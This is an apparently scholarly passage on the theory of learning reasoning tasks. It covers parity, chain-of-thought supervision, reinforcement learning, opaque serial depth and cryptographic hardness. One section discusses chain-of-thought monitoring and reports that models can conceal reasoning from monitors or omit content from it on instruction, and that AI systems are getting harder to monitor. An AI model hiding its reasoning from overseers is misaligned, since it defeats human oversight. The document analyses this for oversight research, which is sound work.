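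Wen and colleagues trained standard transformers on tasks with up to four hidden bits out of 30. The number of examples needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, k, when the models trained without intermediate steps, and linearly when they trained with them. Going through the data many times helped the models trained without steps, which the theorem's conditions allow. In the simplified transformer they analysed, the attention at each step ends up almost entirely on the one hidden bit that the step adds, so a person could read the hidden subset from the trained network.

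Lintilhac and Shaikh find a similar contrast by analyzing the flatness of the loss. Again assuming that training finds a flat solution, they bound the error for a parity of T bits. The bound grows linearly in T with written intermediate steps and exponentially without them.

### Globality degree

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of which tasks need intermediate steps. The *globality degree* of a task is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs in the input, carry a non-negligible amount of information about the answer. "Non-negligible" means that the information shrinks no faster than an inverse polynomial in the input length. A parity of k bits out of n has globality degree k if k is at most n/2, because any k − 1 of the bits reveal nothing about the answer.

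Their main example is the *cycle task*. The input lists the links of a graph, which is either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n points. The model must decide whether two marked points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with 10 million, 25 million and 85 million weights, and the number of updates they needed grew roughly exponentially with n. Once n reached 7, the smallest failed to learn the task within 100,000 updates. In contrast, a transformer reached over 80% accuracy after about 2,000 updates on random graphs with 24 points and 24 links. It seems to have used shortcuts, such as the number of links at each marked point.

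Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to do better than guessing exactly when the globality stays below some constant as the input grows. They proved only that high globality prevents learning on a variant of the cycle task with either one ring or three. The proof also assumes gradients averaged over all inputs, with limited precision or added noise.

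The conjecture that low globality is enough to make a task learnable does not reliably predict what small models learn. Computing the parity of all the bits has the lowest possible globality, because the number of ones determines the answer, yet Altabaa and colleagues' small transformers failed to learn it even for eight bits. This result doesn't refute the conjecture, which is about how difficulty grows with input length.

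When a model writes intermediate steps, the relevant measure is the highest globality of any single step, given the text before it. This maximum is 2 for a running parity. It is 3 for the cycle task if the model writes out the links in order from one marked point until it reaches the other or returns to the start. Transformers learned the cycle task easily when the training data included these steps.

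Letting a model write before it answers is not enough by itself to make a hard task learnable. For the same variant of the cycle task, Abbe and colleagues proved that a transformer still fails if it can write any text before answering but is trained only on whether the final answer is right. They conjecture that this is true of every task with high globality.

### What an end-to-end bound assumes

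An *end-to-end* bound assumes that training uses only inputs and final answers, so it depends on the form of supervision as well as the task. Gradient descent fails to learn the parity of 25 hidden bits from examples labelled only with the answer, but succeeds if each answer is preceded by 24 intermediate digits. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds that the same can happen with very simple models, linear classifiers that repeatedly process their own output. For these models, feedback on final answers can leave a computational obstacle that feedback on the intermediate steps removes.

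Anyone applying an end-to-end bound to a language model therefore has to show that the training text contains no useful intermediate steps and that later training will not produce any. The first is hard to show for text that includes textbooks, forum answers and computer code. Whether later training produces such steps depends on how reinforcement learning works.

### Rare worked examples in pretraining

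In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues studied what happens when only a few training texts contain the intermediate steps. They trained transformers to compute the parity of all the input bits. A fraction p of the examples included the running parity, and the rest gave only the answer.

The model learned the long examples quickly and never learned the short ones. It therefore wrote out the steps with probability p and otherwise guessed a single digit, so its overall accuracy was (1 + p)/2, or 62.5% when p = 0.25.

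*Greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next token, did worse. Every long example starts with a copy of the first bit, and half of the short examples start with the same digit. Once the model has written that digit, the probability of continuing is proportional to p and that of stopping to (1 − p)/2. Stopping is more probable whenever p is below one third, so the model outputs one digit and is right half the time. For 50 bits and p = 0.25, it still did this after about 12.8 million examples.

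Reinforcement learning then solved the task almost immediately. Long answers are always right and short ones are right half the time, so keeping only the correct answers for training doubles the odds of a long answer in each round. With p = 0.25, one round raises the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, or a 40% share of long answers, and greedy decoding then writes out the steps. Reaching the point where it does so takes six rounds when one example in 100 is worked, and 19 when one in a million is.

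Pretraining still has to include enough long worked examples. If it includes none, the odds of producing one start at zero, and doubling them has no effect. Tsilivis and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that the whole process takes a polynomial number of updates unless these examples are exponentially rare.

In their experiments on multiplying five-digit numbers, a quarter of the examples included intermediate steps, and reinforcement learning raised accuracy under greedy decoding from about 0% to nearly 100%. With seven-digit numbers and steps in a tenth of the examples, the model did not learn to write out the steps during pretraining in any of three runs, and reinforcement learning failed too. They also fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy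 to that of a model fine-tuned on worked solutions to all the problems.

### Finding steps by trial and error

If no text contains the steps, reinforcement learning has to find them from attempts scored only by their final answers. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyses a model that already has the necessary skills and must learn which one to use at each step. The *task-advantage ratio* is the chance of a correct final answer when the model chooses a given skill at a given step, divided by the chance when it doesn't. On average, training makes that choice more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

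For a hidden parity, the model goes through the d bits and either includes or skips each one. If it starts by choosing at random, making a correct choice instead of a wrong one multiplies the chance of a right answer by only 1 + 1/2^(d−1), because the choice helps only when all the others are right too. For 30 bits, one correct choice raises that chance from 0.5 to about 0.500000001. Detecting this difference would take more than 10¹⁷ attempts, so reinforcement learning has the same problem as gradient descent on labelled examples.

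Barzilai and colleagues think parity is unusual in this respect. They also analysed tasks in which every wrong step multiplies the chance of success by some factor below one. If that factor is 0.8, a correct step has an advantage of at least 25% over a wrong one, however long the chain is. The number of updates needed then grows only with the square of the chain's length.

This theorem counts only updates, not failed attempts, because the model retries each problem until it succeeds. If a chain has 100 steps and the model initially chooses correctly 90% of the time at each step, its chance of success is 0.9¹⁰⁰, so it needs about 38,000 attempts for each success. These rare rewards are informative, unlike the frequent rewards for parity.

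A weak base model can also learn the wrong method. In one of their examples, the model chooses between two options at each of two steps. Choosing the first option both times is always right, choosing the second both times is right for half of the prompts, and mixing them is always wrong. Suppose the model initially chooses the first option with probability p at each step. Its chance of success is then p if it starts with the first option and (1 − p)/2 if it starts with the second. If p is below one third, the second option succeeds more often, so training reinforces it and accuracy settles at 50%.

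Easy training problems can help a model start learning to write intermediate steps. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified transformer that had to follow links through a graph and was rewarded only for the right final answer. They proved that if enough of the training problems need only a few steps, the transformer learns to write out the path one point at a time and can then solve longer problems. If the share of easy problems shrinks towards zero, learning becomes infeasible. This is compatible with Abbe and colleagues' result on unsupervised writing, because their cycle task contains no easy problems.

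### Revealing part of a solution

Worked solutions that are too few to learn from directly can still guide the search. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaBack, a method that shows the model the first part of a solution and rewards it for completing the rest. Suppose a task has 16 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 65,536 attempts. If it sees the first 15 steps, it succeeds half the time, and once it has learned the last step, training can hide the one before it. The model can then learn the steps one at a time, from last to first, with about even odds of success at each stage. AdaBack adjusts how much of each solution it hides according to how often the model succeeds on that problem.

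Amani and colleagues tested this on a chain of 16 small parities, using 1,024 worked examples and a Llama model with one billion weights. When they fine-tuned the model on the examples and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned only the output format. With AdaBack, it learned to solve the task in under 700 iterations.

AdaBack also helped base models on standard mathematics benchmarks, but it did not help models already trained on most of the problem types. Those models can probably already produce useful steps.

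### Wrong steps and steps from several sources

Random errors in the steps do little harm to learning. Suppose each step of a 16-step running parity is wrong 5% of the time and later steps build on the error. Each digit still follows from the previous digit and the correct bit 95% of the time, so the signal for each step is strong. But the final answer is right only 59% of the time, which makes learning from answers alone even harder.

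Consistent differences between sources are a more serious problem, even if every step is correct. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple rule that writes each new bit by checking whether a weighted sum of the previous d bits is at least zero. Roughly d² final answers contain enough information to learn the result of applying this rule many times, but under cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can learn it from final answers alone. Learning is easy when the intermediate steps are also given and all come from a single source.

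Now suppose two sources use different weights and always reach the same answer by different steps. One source supplies the steps for some inputs and the other for the rest. The learner knows which source produced each training example, so it can fit one predictor to each source. But each predictor is reliable only on the kind of inputs its source handled, and the learner may be unable to tell which kind a new input is. Joshi and colleagues prove that learning can then be as hard as breaking certain cryptographic systems. If the learner is allowed to give two answers, one from each predictor, it can efficiently ensure that at least one is usually right.

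Real training sets mix sources. Joshi and colleagues give the example of MathInstruct, a collection of 13 sets of mathematical solutions, some written in prose and others as programs. They note that it's hard to tell from the question alone which style its solution will have. But their proof needs the division between sources to be unpredictable in the cryptographic sense, which seems unlikely for a collection of mathematics problems.

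They also show that a small set of examples from one source can be more useful than a very large unsorted mixture. If the learner can choose during training which inputs to request steps for, learning becomes efficient again. The number of worked examples it needs from each source then doesn't depend on how accurate the final model must be.

### Longer problems than those in training

A model that has learned to write out steps may still fail when a problem needs more steps than the problems it was trained on. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer to write out six-step paths in graphs with 24 points. It reached perfect accuracy on these, but failed on graphs of the same size that needed 12 steps.

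They improved this by making the model generate each step from only the question and the previous step. A transformer trained on parities of up to 30 bits could then handle 50 or 55 bits, depending on the run. A model trained to add numbers of up to ten digits could add numbers of up to 18 digits. With a less natural input format, the range increased from four digits in training to 26.

How far a model can generalize beyond the lengths it was trained on also depends on the task. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that tracks a value through a series of changes. They proved that if the changes are rotations around a cycle, a model trained on short series can handle much longer ones. If the changes are arbitrary rearrangements of several items, it can handle series longer only by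 a constant factor. One difference is that the values before and after a rotation determine which rotation took place, whereas knowing that the second of five items moved to fourth place leaves 24 possible rearrangements.

The second kind of task is also probably too hard for a transformer of fixed depth to do in a single forward pass, so intermediate steps let the model compute the answer as well as learn how to. Huang and colleagues proved that a model can learn to solve increasingly long problems by repeatedly training on its own solutions to somewhat longer ones. In their experiments, a model started with series of length 5 and then trained on its own solutions for lengths 10, 20 and 40.

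Long chains also require very accurate steps. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, it completes 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time.

### When nobody knows the steps

For some tasks, the people training the model can't write out the intermediate steps. A cipher, for example, consists of simple operations, and anyone with the key could write out each one as training data. Someone who has only the inputs and outputs cannot, so Wies and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply.

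When a mathematical problem is open, no one knows the steps of its solution, though the steps of similar proofs are known. Whether training can find the missing steps depends largely on whether partial progress makes success noticeably more likely. Barzilai and colleagues leave open whether this advantage can be measured in a real language model, or predicted from the base model's behaviour before reinforcement learning.

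## Whether hard tasks force a model to reason in visible text

Some researchers find the depth limit on a forward pass reassuring. If a task needs more dependent steps than one pass can carry out, a model that solves it must have written some of those steps down, and an overseer can read them. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quotes a 2025 position paper's slogan that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". The argument matters in practice because developers often use one AI model to check the written reasoning of another.

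### What the argument assumes

Within one pass, a result from a late layer of a transformer cannot go back to an early layer. It can only get there through the token that the model writes, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. Getting from this fact to readable reasoning takes four premises:

- The task has no shallow solution, so every feasible way of computing the answer involves a longer chain of steps than one pass allows.
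- The model did not do the work during training. Recalling a memorised answer is quick, however hard the answer was to find originally.
- Written text is the only route from late layers back to early ones.
- The text means what it appears to mean.

For most tasks, the claim that no shallow solution exists rests on unproven conjectures about circuits. One example that matters to overseers, given by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve this problem in general. But this is a worst-case result for growing inputs, so a particular plan may still be easy to find.

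The premise about meaning needs separate support, because the depth limit shows only that some information must pass through the tokens, and symbols that no human could interpret would satisfy it equally well. The reason to expect readable text is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting human writing, which gives words their usual meanings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that training for correct answers adds a different incentive, since it rewards useful reasoning whether or not people can follow it. They cite stress tests in which models that needed written reasoning to do a task struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. They also note that concealment is possible in theory, so these tests are evidence about particular models and not a guarantee.

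Even if all four premises hold, the model has to reveal only some of the steps of the hard task. Deciding to pursue a goal the developer didn't intend may take very few steps, so the depth limit gives no reason to expect such a decision to appear in the text.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to measure how much a model can compute between one readable point and the next. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The circuit's depth is again the length of its longest path. Many circuits can compute the same function, so they define a function's depth as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes it and has size at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without this size limit, almost any function would have a small depth,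 because a shallow circuit could store a huge table of answers.

The next step is to mark the values a person can read, normally the prompt and every token the model writes. Each marked value is a function of other marked values, and the *opaque serial depth* is the depth of the deepest of these functions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

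- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies its output rule, which makes a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights (1), adds the four products in pairs (2) and applies its output rule (1), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds them (2), which makes 3.

The total is 9. The same method gives an upper bound of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the Google models analysed, and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, the largest. The length of the text has little effect on the bound, because adding T numbers in pairs takes only about log₂ T rounds. For the 27B model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text from 131,072 tokens to 262,144 adds 20.

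Gemma 3 27B can perform a chain of at most 11,662 dependent operations in one forward pass. A task that required a chain of a million would therefore take at least 86 passes, so the model would have to generate at least 85 tokens before the final one. That minimum is a few sentences of text, much less than a full record of the reasoning.

It is also hard to show that any task needs so much depth. For example, computing the parity of a million bits takes only 20 operations in a row if a circuit combines the bits in a tree of pairs. Proving that a model must reason in visible text requires both an upper bound on the depth it can compute without writing and a proof that the task needs more depth than that.

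The measure is more useful for comparing designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of values that represent each token inside the network, and C the number of thinking steps before the answer.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows like |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes an internal state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
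| Transformer that feeds internal activations back in place of written thoughts | L × C × (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people cannot read | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

If Gemma 3 27B took 1,000 thinking steps by feeding its activations back, the upper bound would rise to roughly 11.7 million. The premise that text is the only route back to the early layers would then be false.

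These figures depend heavily on which values count as readable. The model DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and revises them over repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates an upper bound of 608,016 if the information passed between revisions counts as unreadable, 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. If that information counts as readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary figure.

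*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding, before training starts, which points in a network count as readable. A point counts if pretraining taught it to produce human-understandable material such as text or code, and developers have not since added new kinds of output or modified the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning never changes whether a point counts as readable, even if it makes the text illegible in practice. The rule therefore makes opaque serial depth easy to determine from a model's design, but it does not establish whether the text means what it appears to mean.

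Sheffield and colleagues find that depth by this measure closely follows the number of layers in most open-weight models (those anyone can download) and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

### Moving the written steps into the layers

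A model can learn to do more in a single pass without becoming deeper. The clearest proof concerns hidden parities, which are hard to learn by gradient training on final answers but easy to learn from worked steps. In *implicit chain of thought*, developers first train a model with the steps written out, then gradually remove them so that the model has to compute them internally. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a version of this method works for parity.

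Suppose the hidden subset has eight bits. The worked steps form the same kind of tree that Kim and Suzuki used, here with four pair parities, two parities of four bits and the answer. The transformer has three layers, and training has three stages:

1. All the steps are visible. The first layer learns which two earlier values each step combines.
2. Zeros replace the four pair parities. The first layer can already compute them from the input, so the second layer learns to combine its results into the parities of four bits.
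3. Zeros also replace the parities of four bits. The third layer learns to combine the second layer's results into the answer.

The trained model gives the answer in one forward pass without writing any steps. The theorem covers k hidden bits, where k is a power of 2 and a fixed fraction of the n input bits. It requires log₂ k layers, log₂ k stages with one gradient update each, and a number of examples polynomial in n. For 1,024 hidden bits, that is ten layers and ten stages. The original method removed one step at a time and would need 1,023 stages. Huang, Zhu and colleagues also trained multi-layer transformers this way and saw the deeper layers progressively take over the steps.

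This doesn't contradict the depth limits, because parity has a shallow solution. A model that writes one value at a time needs 1,023 passes for 1,024 bits, but the tree has only ten levels, so a long chain of thought is weak evidence that a task needs much depth. Even when a model needs written steps in its training data to learn a task, it may be able to answer without writing them once trained.

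The proof relies on a setup that makes learning easier than it would be in a real language model. Attention depends only on the positions of the tokens, a fixed function computes the parity of each pair, and a mask restricts each step to values from lower levels of the tree. Training also rounds the attention weights to whole numbers to keep errors from building up between stages. The designer has to know how the steps fit together but doesn't need to know which input bits are in the hidden subset.

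Removing reasoning steps carelessly can make the task almost as hard as if the model had never seen them. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a transformer with one attention layer. It defines an *order-r interaction* as a value that depends on r earlier values jointly but is independent of any smaller group of them. The parity of four bits has order 4 in terms of the bits, but order 2 in terms of the parities of the two pairs.

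When a step of order r has m earlier positions to choose from, the part of the gradient that identifies the right ones shrinks like 1/m^r. The sampling noise for N examples is about 1/(m√N), so N must be at least on the order of m^(2(r−1)), ignoring a logarithmic factor, for the signal to exceed the noise. If m is 100, an order-2 step takes about 10,000 examples and an order-4 step about a trillion. Hiding the pair parities therefore greatly increases the number of examples needed, unless the model's internal state already contains them.

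The staged method avoids this because each layer it trains has to learn only an order-2 step, and the layer below already provides the values for that step. Li and colleagues supplied those values another way, by training the model's hidden states to match the written steps they replaced. The model performed about as well as one that wrote its reasoning out, and ran 54.4 times faster. They also note that some chains barely need this help. For example, a model can go straight from "Louvre" to "Europe" by association, but arithmetic steps depend on each other too closely to skip.

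An overseer cannot assume that a model will always need visible text for a task just because it needed text while learning it. How far ordinary training moves reasoning steps into the model's layers has to be measured.

### How much current models do without writing

Researchers measure what a model can do without visible reasoning by making it answer immediately and checking how long people need for the problems it solves. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks from different domains to estimate the typical time a person takes on tasks that a model gets right half the time without writing anything first.

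*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested recent models on mathematics problems. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best of the models tested earlier. If Astra's training data included similar problems, it could have recalled part of the solutions, and the 40-minute figure would overstate how much it can work out in one pass.

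The forty minutes a person spends on a problem do not measure how many dependent steps it requires. A student tries one idea at a time and spends much of the time on ideas that fail, whereas a network can do many computations in parallel and may find the right approach at once. The result is therefore compatible with all the theorems on depth, but it undermines the practical version of the argument, which treats a task's difficulty for people as a sign that the model will have to write out its reasoning. According to OpenAI, Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so extra depth is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

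Better pretraining is probably part of the explanation. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers found that the ability to work without writing improves as a base model's *perplexity* falls, and that some architecture changes also improve it. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pretraining is designed to lower perplexity, so developers who pursue better models in the usual way will tend to get models that can do more without writing.

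A plausible reason for the connection is that human text often states a result without the working, and predicting the result well requires doing the working internally. Some texts also give an argument in full while others abbreviate the same kind of argument, which is a little like the staged training for parity. But this is a conjecture, and the theorem about parity is not evidence that it happens in ordinary pretraining.

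Wang, Low and colleagues also studied how well models can control what their written reasoning contains, which matters for whether that text can be trusted. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control. They call their two measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. AISI similarly found that recent models were better than earlier ones at following explicit instructions about what to leave out of their reasoning, although this was still hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

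AISI's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

### What is left of the reassurance

A given transformer must pass intermediate results through its tokens when a task needs more depth than one pass provides, and no amount of training removes that limit. But training can bring a model much closer to the limit. Until then, the point at which the model has to write out intermediate results depends on what it has learned as well as on how many layers it has. A new architecture could also move the limit itself a long way in one step.

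Overseers therefore need to know both a model's depth and what it can do without writing out its reasoning. Developers can calculate the depth before training, so they can reject a design that would allow long unreadable computations. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers publish the depth alongside direct tests of monitorability. The tests have to be repeated for each new model, since counting layers would not have revealed the jump from six minutes to 40.

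Monitoring a model's visible reasoning is most reliable for tasks far beyond what the model can do in one pass. AISI likewise thinks monitoring is still useful, especially where misbehaviour would be hard to conceal or would require long reasoning. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own, and the range of tasks that require long reasoning is shrinking.

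## Cryptographic and undecidability arguments that cover every learner

Developers can try to get around a limit on gradient descent or on a single forward pass by using another training method, another architecture or more written steps. Cryptographic arguments rule out all of these for certain tasks, because they apply to every efficient learner, including those not yet invented. Undecidability arguments also apply to slow learners, because they start from the fact that no program, however long it runs, can correctly answer every question of certain kinds.

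### Why no efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function

A *pseudorandom function* uses a secret key to turn each input into an output, here a single bit. Anyone with the key can compute the output quickly, but without the key, no efficient procedure can tell the function from a truly random one, whose output for each input is decided by a separate coin flip. This holds even if the procedure chooses the inputs itself.

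When Valiant introduced PAC learning, he pointed out that nobody can learn such functions efficiently. The proof turns any successful learner into a code breaker. Suppose a learner needs 1,000 examples to predict new outputs with 60% accuracy. An attacker has a sealed box that contains either a pseudorandom function or a truly random one, and does the following:

1. Feed 1,000 random inputs into the box and show the learner the inputs and outputs.
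2. Choose a new random input and ask the learner to predict the output.
3. Feed that input into the box and check the prediction.

If the function is truly random, its value on the new input is independent of the earlier values, so the learner is right half the time, but if the function is pseudorandom, the learner is right 60% of the time. After 1,000 repetitions, the attacker has counted about 500 or about 600 correct predictions and can tell which kind of function is in the box. But no efficient procedure can tell the two kinds apart, so the learner cannot exist. The same reasoning excludes any accuracy noticeably above 50%.

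This is average-case hardness, since it applies to a random key and uniformly random inputs. Unlike a parity, a pseudorandom function remains hard to learn even when the learner can choose its own inputs. Such a learner can find a hidden parity immediately by trying the inputs that contain a single 1.

### Small networks that nobody can learn

In 1989 Michael Kearns and Valiant showed that much simpler functions can be equally hard to learn. They used public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. A learner can therefore make its own training examples by picking messages, encrypting them, and labeling each encrypted version with the original message's last bit. If it could learn to predict this label for new encrypted messages, it could read the last bit of other people's messages without the key.

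A toy version of RSA encryption shows how simple the function can be. Encrypting a number means cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33, so 4 becomes 31. Decrypting means raising the result to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder, which turns 31 back into 4. Real systems replace 33 with a number hundreds of digits long. Kearns and Valiant also include repeated squares of the encrypted number in the input. Here 31, 31² and 31⁴ leave the remainders 31, 4 and 16. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, multiplying these remainders decrypts the message: the product is 1,984, which leaves the remainder 4.

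The extra numbers don't help an attacker, because anyone can compute them. But they make decryption much easier for someone with the key, who only has to multiply the right ones together. Constant-depth threshold circuits can do this multiplication, so if RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn every constant-depth network of threshold units.

Later proofs covered even smaller networks. In 2006 Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used lattice-based encryption to prove hardness for networks with a single hidden layer of threshold units. In 2022 Sitan Chen and colleagues showed that networks with two hidden layers of standard units are hard to learn even from Gaussian inputs and error-free labels, so such proofs do not always need artificial inputs.

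The threshold rule that Joshi and colleagues studied computes each new bit from the previous d bits, so running it for T steps amounts to evaluating a chain of threshold units. Under a lattice assumption, they prove that no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing on all chains of up to g(d) units, if g(d) grows faster than log d · log log d (about 33 when d is 1,024). Under a different assumption, about pseudorandom generators whose output bits each depend on only a few seed bits, the same result holds for any g(d) that grows without limit. Their learner also sees intermediate steps from two sources, and learning from final answers alone is at least as hard.

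### Parity with wrong labels

Gaussian elimination fails when some labels are wrong, because it adds many equations together and the errors accumulate. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual assumption about this noisy version of parity, which is that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random hidden subset with constant probability once the number of bits is large enough.

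The best known algorithm for a constant error rate, by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman, takes time 2^(O(n/log n)) for n bits. It is a form of elimination that adds as few equations as possible. Suppose there are 100 bits and 10% of the labels are wrong. The algorithm divides the bits into five blocks of 20. A block has about a million possible patterns, so among several million examples, many share the same pattern in the first block. Adding two examples that match there, with 1 + 1 = 0, cancels that block. Repeating this for the next three blocks leaves only the last one, and each resulting equation combines 16 of the original examples. Some of these equations contain a single 1, and their labels indicate whether that bit belongs to the hidden subset.

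The combined label is correct with probability (1 + 0.8¹⁶)/2, or only 51.4%, so the algorithm takes a majority vote over tens of thousands of equations. The calculation needs on the order of 10¹¹ examples, far fewer than the 10³⁰ possible subsets. More blocks would make matching patterns easier to find, but each extra block doubles the number of labels in a combination and brings the combined label's accuracy closer to 50%.

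For uniformly random inputs, the same subexponential algorithm also handles labels that an adversary has corrupted. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) points out that known methods reduce this problem to the one with random errors.

### Why the proofs need assumptions

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist, that RSA is secure or that noisy parity is hard. If P equalled NP, a learner could efficiently find the shortest program that fits its data, and with enough examples that program would also predict new data. An unconditional proof that some efficiently computable family has no efficient learner would therefore also prove that P and NP differ, which is a major open problem. Statistical query (SQ) bounds avoid this difficulty by restricting what the learner sees.

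The evidence for these assumptions is that cryptographers have tried for decades to break them and failed. AI models now also search for attacks, and in late 2026 their results affected several assumptions used in learning theory.

| Assumption | What it makes hard to learn | Effect of the 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudorandom functions exist | Efficient programs in general | None published |
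| RSA is secure | Constant-depth threshold networks | None published |
| Problems on arbitrary lattices are hard | Networks with one hidden layer, short chains of threshold units | No refutation |
| Noisy parity is hard | Parity with wrong labels | None published |
| Generators that use a few seed bits per output are secure | Even shorter chains | Only an exponential-time version fails |
| Ring-LWE is hard for quantum computers | Constant-depth circuits, for quantum learners | Weakened or refuted, depending on the version |
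| Exponential-time hypothesis | Exact training of some small networks | Refuted |

### The lattice results of November 2026

A *lattice* is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Finding the shortest step between two points is hard, and so is estimating its length within a modest factor. Oded Regev proved in 2005 that an efficient algorithm for typical cases of learning with errors (LWE) would let a quantum computer solve such problems on every lattice.

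Practical encryption uses *structured* lattices, whose extra algebraic properties make it more efficient. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the extra structure. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm, found by one of its models, that exploits this structure.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, examined the algorithm. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^(poly(k) · log n), where k is the number of structured components and n is the size of each. For fixed k this is *quasi-polynomial*, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. As n rises from 256 to 1,024, n^(log₂ n) rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰, while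 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴.

The algorithm doesn't threaten current standards. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest standard settings. Since n is 256 at those settings, the hidden factors must make the exponent more than 15 times larger. The speedup also comes from increasing n, but the standards keep n fixed and gain strength by increasing k. Still, CIRG expects the attack to improve, and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson notes that people very often improve constants. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard".

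Most lattice-based hardness results in learning theory use arbitrary lattices instead. Joshi and colleagues assume that two problems on such lattices, GapSVP and SIVP, take quantum computers more than subexponential time in the worst case. The title of Anthropic's paper also includes "integral lattices", but Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better attack on any mainstream system that uses unstructured lattices. Other results in the same release strengthen the theoretical case for those systems.

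Algorithms for unstructured LWE on ordinary computers have improved a little. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes time 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) for some settings. The improvement is small because ln ln n grows very slowly, reaching only about 3 when n is a billion. Subexponential hardness usually means that, for some constant c below 1, no algorithm runs in time 2^(n^c). Hu's algorithm is much slower than that, so it doesn't contradict this assumption.

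Ring-LWE appears in one set of learning results. In 2019 Srinivasan Arunachalam and colleagues proved that if no polynomial-time quantum algorithm solves it, then no efficient quantum learner can learn constant-depth threshold circuits from uniformly random inputs. A quasi-polynomial attack does not strictly contradict this assumption, but the assumption then holds only if the fastest quantum algorithm's running time is more than polynomial and at most quasi-polynomial. For circuits without majority gates, they assumed that Ring-LWE also resists considerably slower quantum algorithms. That assumption fails if Anthropic's algorithm covers their version of the problem. Both theorems concern quantum learners, so the attack's effect on them does not change what is known about training on ordinary computers.

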